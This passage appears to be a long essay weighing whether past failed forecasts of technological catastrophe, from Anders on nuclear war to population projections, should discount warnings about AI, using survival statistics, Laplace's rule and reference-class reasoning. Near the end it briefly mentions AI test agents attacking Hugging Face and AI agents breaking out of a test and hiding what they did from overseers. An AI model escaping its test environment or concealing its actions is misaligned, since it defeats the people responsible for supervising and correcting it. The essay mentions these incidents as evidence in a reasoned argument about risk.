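*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists several occasions when leaders or their advisers thought a nuclear attack was a real possibility. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, officials briefed President Kennedy on an option for striking first. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 at one in three. In 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought with aircraft, missiles and drones, the first time two nuclear-armed countries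 had done so on a large scale.

Kennedy did not know all the risks. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

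These stories are frightening evidence that the world came too close to nuclear war, but also that something helped prevent it. Similarly, if an airline has ten near-collisions and no crash, its planes are getting too close, but something is also keeping them apart. If Petrov had reported an attack, for example, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate, and nobody knows how likely that was.

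Even participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred. Spread over the 81 years since Hiroshima, Kennedy's one in three averages about 0.5% a year from that crisis alone, and Bundy's figure averages about forty times less. We can learn even less about the accuracy of such estimates from the American one for Crimea, because it applied only if Ukraine's troops advanced far enough, and they never did.

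### What survival proves

The absence of nuclear war does rule out some estimates. If the risk of nuclear war in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through a year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 81 years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

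If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been a constant 10% since 1945, the world would have had about a 0.02% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance would have been about 2%, and at 1%, about 44%.

If a historian in 1945 thought that yearly risks of 1% and 5% were equally likely, 81 years without a nuclear war should make her about 97% sure that the lower figure was right. But if she were choosing between 0.1% and 1%, the same 81 years should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 68%. The record is therefore good evidence against forecasts of imminent war, but poor evidence against warnings that a low yearly risk was still too high.

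The same method can roughly test Anders's claim that another Hiroshima was "probable", though he didn't indicate over what period. If he meant a better than even chance within thirty years, the risk had to be at least 2.3% a year. At 2.3% a year, the chance of reaching today without a nuclear attack was only about 15%, so he was probably wrong. If he meant within two centuries, a risk of 0.35% a year would have been enough, and he might well have been right.

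The risk has not been constant. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. The calculation still puts a limit on the average risk over the whole period, but we can learn little from it about the risk today. If the risk jumped to 3% a year in 2022, there was still an 89% chance that the next four years would pass without a nuclear attack, so people could easily have failed to notice the increase.

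A low yearly risk also adds up. Bunn points out that even a risk of one in a thousand per year gives a chance of nearly 10% over a century, odds at which most people would not board a plane.

In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders anticipated that people would cite the years without nuclear war as evidence against him. He imagined an opponent arguing that the most dangerous period was the beginning, when nobody had any experience with the bomb, and that "the exam is already behind us". He replied that people must not mistake "not yet" for "never". He compared his position with that of the early Christians, who expected the world to end in their lifetimes and had to explain, year after year, why it had not. But he thought they had no good reason to expect the end, whereas he did because the bomb existed.

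Anders was right that "not yet" doesn't mean "never", but he wrote as if the years without nuclear self-destruction counted for nothing. He compared the world to a sleigh racing unstoppably towards an abyss, already in a catastrophic situation before it falls. A sleigh like that should have gone over the edge by now. Nuclear self-destruction could still happen, but each year without it is a small piece of evidence that the risk is lower than it looked, and 81 such years add up to quite a lot of evidence.

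A danger can be permanent without making disaster certain. If the risk of war each decade stays above some fixed level, however low, war will eventually come. But suppose the risk is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The danger never disappears, yet the chance that war never comes is about four in five. People can't forget how to make the bomb, but the long-term outlook depends more on whether they can keep making its use less likely.

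All these figures are for a nuclear attack in war, which is far more likely than human extinction. If one nuclear war in twenty would kill everyone, a 1% yearly risk of war means a 0.05% yearly risk of extinction, which is hard to distinguish from zero using only 81 years of survival as evidence. The record is therefore a much better test of Snow's prediction of nuclear explosions than of Anders's claims about the end of mankind.

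### Warnings that are meant to fail

Perhaps the world survived because people heeded the warnings of Anders, Russell and the others. If so, its survival doesn't prove them wrong. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will be dead in ten years unless he quits isn't wrong if the smoker quits and lives to ninety.

Anders hoped to be wrong. A University of California dissertation about him is titled *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*. In his 1972 collection he called people like himself "prophylactic apocalypticists", who warn of the end only to prevent it and would be delighted to look foolish every day. In a fable by Anders, retold by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody believes, so he dresses in mourning. His neighbours ask who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow."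 That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that Noah's words may turn out to be false.

This defence requires that people did change course, and that the warnings contributed to the change. The first part is doubtful. The number of nuclear warheads rose from about 20,000 in 1960 to 70,300 in 1986, yet the predicted self-destruction did not happen. That counts against the forecasts, though not decisively, since people can take a serious risk for decades and survive.

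There is better evidence that moral feeling against the bomb had some effect. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although both were losing to opponents who had none. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain this. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders had come to see using them as unacceptable, partly because the public did. But leaders also worried about their allies, about a wider war and about whether the bombs would have been militarily useful in a jungle.

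It is harder to give Anders much of the credit. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, report that his 1972 collection appeared after the first anti-nuclear movement had collapsed, in a first printing of 3,300 copies. The publisher reissued it in 1981 as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat"), during the protests against new American missiles in Europe, and it had sold about 13,000 copies by the end of the decade. One psychology student wrote to tell him that the peace movement had finally discovered his books. Dries and Walker say historians have yet to work out how much influence he had. They also think people stopped listening to him partly because the apocalypse did not come.

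The defence creates a problem for Anders, too. He held that people were unable to fear the bomb as much as it deserved. If warnings helped to save the world, then enough people were able to fear the bomb and act on their fear. The more he insists that his forecast prevented the disaster, the weaker his claim that people were too blind to respond to it, and vice versa.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count as heeding the warning. Snow named a test ban as the first step, so people can at least argue about how accurate his forecast was. Anders's condition was that all mankind should take an insight to heart, which nobody can check.

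### Who is left to keep score?

The forecast Anders cared about most was that mankind would perish. If it did, he wrote in 1956, it would be as if nothing had ever existed, and no one would be left to record the fact. People can therefore only ever see a forecast of human extinction fail.

This is an *observer selection effect*, which occurs when the evidence people can see depends on their being there to see it. Some people conclude that we can't learn anything about the risk of extinction from our survival, because we were bound to find that we had survived, whatever the risk was.

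That goes too far. Suppose there were a thousand worlds with a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another thousand with a 5% risk. After 81 years, about 443 of the first thousand would still have people, but only about 16 of the second. People in all 459 surviving worlds would see a history without extinction. If they all concluded that they lived in a safer world, more than 96% of them would be right.

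The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a story about a firing squad. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner, and they all miss. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and some would not count worlds in this way. They think a person should start from the fact that he exists and ask what else he has learned. On that view, he may learn nothing from the lack of a catastrophe so far.

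This dispute doesn't affect most of the nuclear record. Nearly any nuclear war would leave survivors who knew about it, and a single bomb on a single city would leave almost everybody alive. The absence of such wars and bombings since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence against Snow's forecast and against Anders's expectation of another Hiroshima. The selection effect matters only for wars that would kill everyone, or so many people that nobody would be left to write about forecasts.

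However, survivorship bias may distort the record of near misses. If every serious false alarm had led to extinction, the survivors would know only about the mild ones and would think that officers like Petrov always recognize false alarms.

### Exaggeration as a method

Anders could also reply to anyone checking his forecasts that he exaggerated on purpose. In the introduction to *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, he wrote that some things are invisible to the naked eye unless enlarged, so a writer must either exaggerate them or give up trying to understand them. He compared his method to a microscope. By this reasoning, a calm description of the bomb won't help people who have grown so used to it that they no longer notice it.

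Scholars who admire Anders take his exaggeration seriously. Munster and Sylvest see his "distinct philosophy of exaggeration" as a way of supporting the imagination. *Panikmacher, ein Ehrenwort* (Bauer, 2023), a review of a book on Anders by Dries, reports Dries's view that readers misunderstand Anders if they treat his rhetoric as mere ornament.

Anders's comparison of exaggeration to a microscope is apt, but it weakens his case. A biologist who knows that her microscope enlarges a cell 400 times can work out the cell's real size. Anders never says how much he exaggerates. This did little harm when he wrote that people could imagine perhaps ten dead, because readers could see that the number was only an illustration. But a reader who wants to know how likely a nuclear war is can't tell how much to discount the word "probable".

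Exaggeration also can't excuse all his forecasts, because he sometimes said that he was not exaggerating. Critics complained that he used religious words such as "apocalypse" to make the bomb sound more terrible. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders answered that it was the prophets who had been speaking in metaphors, even if they did not know it, and that the word had had a literal meaning only since 1945. He called the new threat "objectively serious". In the same essay he called the catastrophe probable, so it is fair to read that forecast literally.

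## Do past claims of unprecedented technology weaken warnings about AI?

Anders was one of many serious people who expected a new technology to destroy civilisation. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists several others. After armies had used poison gas in the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau expected a nuclear war and did not believe that anything could prevent it. Mueller, also a political scientist, thinks the fear of AI is the latest of these alarms. His argument can be set out like this:

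1. Serious thinkers have repeatedly called a technology unprecedented and uncontrollable, and warned of catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe did not follow.
3. People who warn about AI are making the same kind of claim.
4. A kind of claim that has always failed deserves little weight.
5. Warnings about AI therefore deserve little weight.

Some of the failed forecasts were quite scientific. In a November 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population. They calculated that if growth kept accelerating in the same way, the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the formula matched the real figures until the 1990s. The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts with two other famous warnings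 about growth, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, and thinks that charts and simulations give all of them an "illusory objectivity".

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar comparison. Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and compares it with Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear war. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

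### Is AI like electricity?

Another sceptical argument is based on past technologies instead of past warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change society too, which would give people time to adapt. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies, and they reject the view of it as something like a separate species.

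This is a better argument than Mueller's, because we can learn something about how businesses adopt machines from the history of electricity, while Wells's despair mostly reflects Wells himself. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to it. A person could agree that AI will most likely spread as electricity did and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

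That September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so a laboratory breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about their thesis. They said the same of AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on what it can do lie outside it, such as slow institutions. They also wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals did not seem particularly hard.

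Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work is relevant to how quickly people adopt AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they wrote with others that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. An agent that books the right flight nineteen times out of twenty is fairly accurate, but a travel agency that can't tell which booking is wrong still has to check all twenty.

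The attack on Hugging Face poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the harm came during development, while OpenAI was only testing its agents. They could reply that running tens of thousands of agents with a way onto the internet is deployment, and that isolating them properly is ordinary engineering. They may be right, but if a test counts as deployment, there may be only days between building a system and suffering its effects, and their argument depends on that gap being much longer.

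Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. A year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, though people still directed much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything, because their views are closely connected.

### The sceptics' own record

People who warn about AI have answered that the sceptics have made failed forecasts too. Alexander (2026) discusses Pinker's forecasts in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022 both men joined a debate about why GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and then added one. Alexander thought larger models would get such questions right. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander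 accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just before machines reach human ability.

If old forecasts count, these should too, and they are more relevant than Morgenthau's because they concern the same technology. But they are evidence about how capable AI will become, and capable AI need not cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, later another author of *AI 2027*, who wrote an essay in 2021 on what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of its effects on society, which he conceded.

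A more cynical objection is that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is a good answer to this objection, but it doesn't distinguish AI from the earlier cases, because Snow and von Foerster were also scientists with nothing to sell.

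Another sceptic, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, argued that it is pure speculation to expect machines to build machines smarter than people, since nobody can say what operations this would take. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that her argument "proves too much". Nobody can describe exactly how a future invention will work without having more or less invented it, so the same reasoning would rule out expecting any invention.

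Mueller's argument has a similar problem. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". If a colleague had warned a minister in 1939 that one atomic bomb could destroy a city, the minister could have answered, correctly, that people had been predicting terrible new weapons for decades, but the bomb would still have worked six years later.

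### Right about the power, wrong about the result

Nuclear weapons best show that a claim of novelty can be true even if the forecast attached to it fails. Dawsey notes that Anders called people after 1945 "the first Titans", and Anders was right about their power. The hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini in 1954 released several times as much energy as all the bombs Allied aircraft dropped in the Second World War. No earlier weapon could have killed most of a country's people in an afternoon, but the nuclear war that was forecast did not follow.

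Sceptics can point to a record of failed forecasts of catastrophe. That record is evidence against the argument that AI must be catastrophic because it is new, since the atomic bomb was also new and the catastrophe people forecast has not happened. But it gives no reason to think that AI is an ordinary invention, because people were often right that earlier inventions were out of the ordinary.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes claims about direction from claims about speed and scale. He says that people who work on AI safety commonly expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI, become far more capable than people, and then transform the world very quickly, whereas electricity took decades. He points out that each of these beliefs combines both kinds of claim. Someone can be right about the direction but wrong about the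 speed, as von Foerster was about population growth.

### Five cases or twenty?

How much should a run of failed warnings lower the probability of the next one? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for short records like this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no catastrophe in 5 cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14%, that the next case will be one. With none in 20 cases, it gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. Even after twenty false alarms in a row, the estimated risk would be higher than most people would accept from a new aeroplane. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The 4.5% estimate is lower,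 but not by enough to justify ignoring Hubinger's warning.

However, Laplace's rule assumes that before the first case every rate of disaster from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It therefore starts with a 1/2 chance that a new technology will end civilisation, an estimate hardly anyone would start with. If a historian instead starts as if she had already seen 98 harmless technologies, the rule gives her a chance of 1/100 before she looks at the record.

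| | Before any cases | No catastrophe in 5 | No catastrophe in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's starting point | 50% | 14% | 4.5% |
| The historian's starting point | 1% | 0.95% | 0.83% |

The same twenty cases reduce one estimate by more than nine tenths and the other by a sixth. The record is therefore a strong argument against the view that such warnings usually come true, but it should barely change the mind of someone who already thought they came true about once in a hundred times.

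It is also hard to say how many cases there have been. Mueller quotes Morgenthau, the historian Arnold Toynbee, the diplomat Joseph Grew and the 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*, but all four warnings were about another world war, so they could count as four false alarms or as one. *The Population Bomb* and von Foerster's paper could likewise count as one, because both were about population. *The Limits to Growth* may not belong on the list, because in 1972 it predicted that the limits would be reached within the next hundred years, and that period isn't over.

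Whoever makes the list also has to decide what counts as a failure. The war the prime minister feared did come and killed about 40 million people in Europe. Armies hardly used gas on the battlefield, and European civilisation survived, so Mueller can count the warning as wrong. But a survivor in Warsaw in 1945 might well have thought it was largely right.

A sceptic who lists Mumford, Anders and Jonas as failed prophets also counts two more cases than the evidence supports. Only Anders fully fits the first premise, because Mumford thought the megamachine was ancient and Jonas did not estimate how likely disaster was.

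Famous warnings are a poor sample too. People forget the calm forecasts, and they also tend to forget the warnings that came true, because these come to look like common sense. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson, whom few people have heard of, correctly warned that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before people noticed that it was slowly poisoning them.

Past warnings can be used to support or to discount warnings about AI. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people ignored. He responds with two dangers that were exaggerated, the overpopulation forecast by Thomas Malthus and the "millennium bug" in computers' dates. He adds that Yudkowsky himself once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That forecast should count against Yudkowsky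 more than Malthus's does, since it is his own. But Shariatmadari also says that someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

### One long warning?

It may be a mistake to treat the fear of AI as a separate case. In 2002, Nick Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically ruin its future. Researchers who study such risks have often thought of themselves as pioneers. In 2009, Bostrom counted "three serious books and one major paper" on the subject from recent years. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed it.

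Hecker's (2018) Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, argues that Bostrom and his colleagues had more predecessors than they thought. Hecker reads their work alongside that of Heidegger, Arendt and Anders. In Hecker's view, all three had already seen technology transforming the human condition on its own terms, which was the change that worried the newer researchers. Bostrom and his colleagues wanted to measure the dangers and reduce them, while the older writers mainly wanted to understand what had happened to people who could now destroy themselves.

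Heidegger is less helpful than Arendt or Anders to anyone who wants to prevent extinction. He thought that modern technology rests on seeing the world as something to be mastered, and that any action taken in this spirit would make the danger worse. On this view, even the wish to save the species is another attempt at mastery. Hecker calls this an impasse and turns to Arendt and Anders because they kept much of Heidegger's criticism but also cared whether humanity survived and thought politics could help.

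Hecker also finds a puzzle in the newer research, which treats the future as a technical problem with a best solution. Its goal is to save *humanity*, but a purely technical description doesn't explain what is valuable about humanity. The debate about AI makes the puzzle harder to avoid, since people hope that a superintelligent machine would solve all their problems and fear that it would replace them. Jonas put the word "genuine" into his imperative because of a similar worry. The puzzle is a real philosophical one, but it isn't evidence about how likely such a machine is.

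If Hecker is right, the researchers can't present their worry as a discovery that owes nothing to the older alarms, which helps the sceptic. But the sceptic can no longer count Anders's warning and Bostrom's as independent alarms if both belong to one long argument about what technology does to human beings. The lack of a disaster so far also doesn't show whether that argument is sound.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern in how societies come to expect technological doom. Its author suspects there is one because there have been so many such expectations and they have spread in such similar ways. But the article also says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. This is right, because an account of why stories about the end of the world attract people would explain belief in a true story just as well as belief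 in a false one.

### What does hearing the claim add?

Mueller's conclusion that the warnings "deserve little weight" could mean that most warnings like this are false, or that hearing one should not change anybody's mind. Even if most are false, hearing one could still be a good reason for some people to change their minds.

Take 10,000 powerful new technologies, and suppose that 2% of them, or 200, really do threaten humanity. Suppose serious people call the technology unprecedented in 90% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. They will then make the claim about 180 of the dangerous technologies and 2,940 of the 9,800 harmless ones, or 3,120 in all. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given that somebody has made the claim about it, is

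180 / 3,120 ≈ 5.8%.

So about 94% of these alarms are false, as the sceptic says. Yet an alarm nearly triples the probability that a technology is dangerous, from 2% to 5.8%. If nobody calls the technology unprecedented, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

The result depends mainly on how often people make the claim about harmless technologies. If they make it about 80% of them, hearing it raises the probability only from 2% to 2.2%, and the sceptic is right to give it little weight. A long list of false alarms ought to support the sceptic here, but we can't work out the percentage without also knowing how many harmless technologies arrived without an alarm. That count would have to include zips, ballpoint pens and microwave ovens, or at least the more powerful inventions that nobody raised an alarm about.

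Counting past false alarms about technology would be difficult, as the railways show. Some Victorians worried that train journeys could drive passengers mad. People now sometimes cite this as an early technological panic, but none of those Victorians had a plausible account of how trains might end the world. The false-alarm rate is very high if every fear of a new machine counts, but low if only fears of human extinction count.

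### Which cases is AI like?

Everything belongs to many classes at once. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to at least three, and people in each die at different rates. An insurer who wants to know his chance of dying this year has to choose a class, and she can't tell from the death rates which to choose. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In a 2007 article, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek argued that all the main accounts of probability face a version of it, although it had seemed to be a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. He concluded that probabilities are always conditional, so it makes no sense to ask for the chance of something without saying what one is taking as given.

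AI belongs with other technologies that people have called apocalyptic, none of which has ended the world. It also belongs with general-purpose technologies like electricity, which have mostly made people richer. But if it became far more capable than people, it could also belong with species that arrived somewhere new and outcompeted those already there. Many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after humans reached them.

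Narayanan and Kapoor reject this last class when they say that AI is not like a separate species. Yudkowsky rejects the electricity class, because a power station doesn't pursue aims of its own. The two sides first decide what AI is and then choose the class that matches, so they can't use the base rate to settle their disagreement. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that people like the comparison with electricity because they want it to be true. That is no doubt the case for many people, but some are also drawn to the idea of an apocalypse.

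Base rates can still be useful despite Hájek's point. The insurer predicts well from the man's age and smoking because she knows how they affect the heart and lungs, and she ignores the colour of his car. Past warnings about technology can help in the same way if the earlier dangers had something in common with AI that explains why disaster did or didn't follow. *Memetic Judo #1*, another forum post written in defence of AI warnings, concedes that the argument from failed prophets is a legitimate induction but calls it weak because it simply extends a trend. Finding out what kept the trend going would strengthen the argument.

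### Would the same things save people again?

Overpopulation is the easiest case. Parents in most countries chose to have fewer children, and farmers used new kinds of wheat and rice to grow far more food on the same land. Nobody had to enforce an agreement between rival powers. For AI to resemble this, something would have to slow it down as it grew. Shortages of chips or electricity might do so, as might cautious customers, and these are among the limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But they would help only if they took effect before AI became dangerous.

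Recht unintentionally gives a reason to expect less help. He complains that forecasts such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what technology companies already want to build and are spending trillions of dollars on. If he is right, AI differs from overpopulation. In the 1960s nobody was trying to cause a famine and many people were working to prevent one, whereas thousands of engineers are now working to make the forecasts of AI's abilities come true. Recht goes too far when he says that the companies want their machine to rule the Earth, since they say they want one that people can control. Still, their work makes the technical half of the forecast more likely to come true.

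Fear for their own cities probably helped keep leaders on both sides of the Cold War from using nuclear weapons. That fear could also restrain a president considering using AI against a rival. It would not restrain a machine with its own goals, which might have no cities to lose. It would also do little about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that process never produces a moment as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis.

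Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, which affected software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But Italy, which had done much less to prepare, also had few problems. The repairs prevented some failures, and the danger was also smaller than many people had feared. An outsider who knew only that no disaster happened could not have told how much the repairs had contributed.

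Mueller himself thinks restraint explains part of the record. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". This fits badly with his complaint about alarmists, since people decide to restrain an innovation only after someone has persuaded them that it is dangerous. If restraint saved them before, they have a reason to listen to the next warning. Mueller could answer that the Cold War ended because Soviet leaders changed their minds about politics, and that frightening books had little to do with it. That is a fair reply about the Cold War, but it means that the war's end isn't an example of society restraining an innovation.

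Mueller also complains that the people who warn about AI have protected themselves from being proved wrong. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone survives, they can say they were 90% right. The same is true of any single 10% forecast, including one for rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of them, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but Harford reports that he also said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

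Harford describes a more promising approach, which Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, is helping to develop. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's people. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters as the years pass. If small disasters are much more common than the forecasters expected, people will have a reason to worry about the large ones.

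Small disasters are evidence about the risk of large ones only if the two have similar causes. A bank losing a billion pounds because its software misread a decimal point is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. AI agents breaking out of a test and hiding what they did from the people in charge is stronger evidence, because a much more capable system could cause a much larger disaster in the same way.
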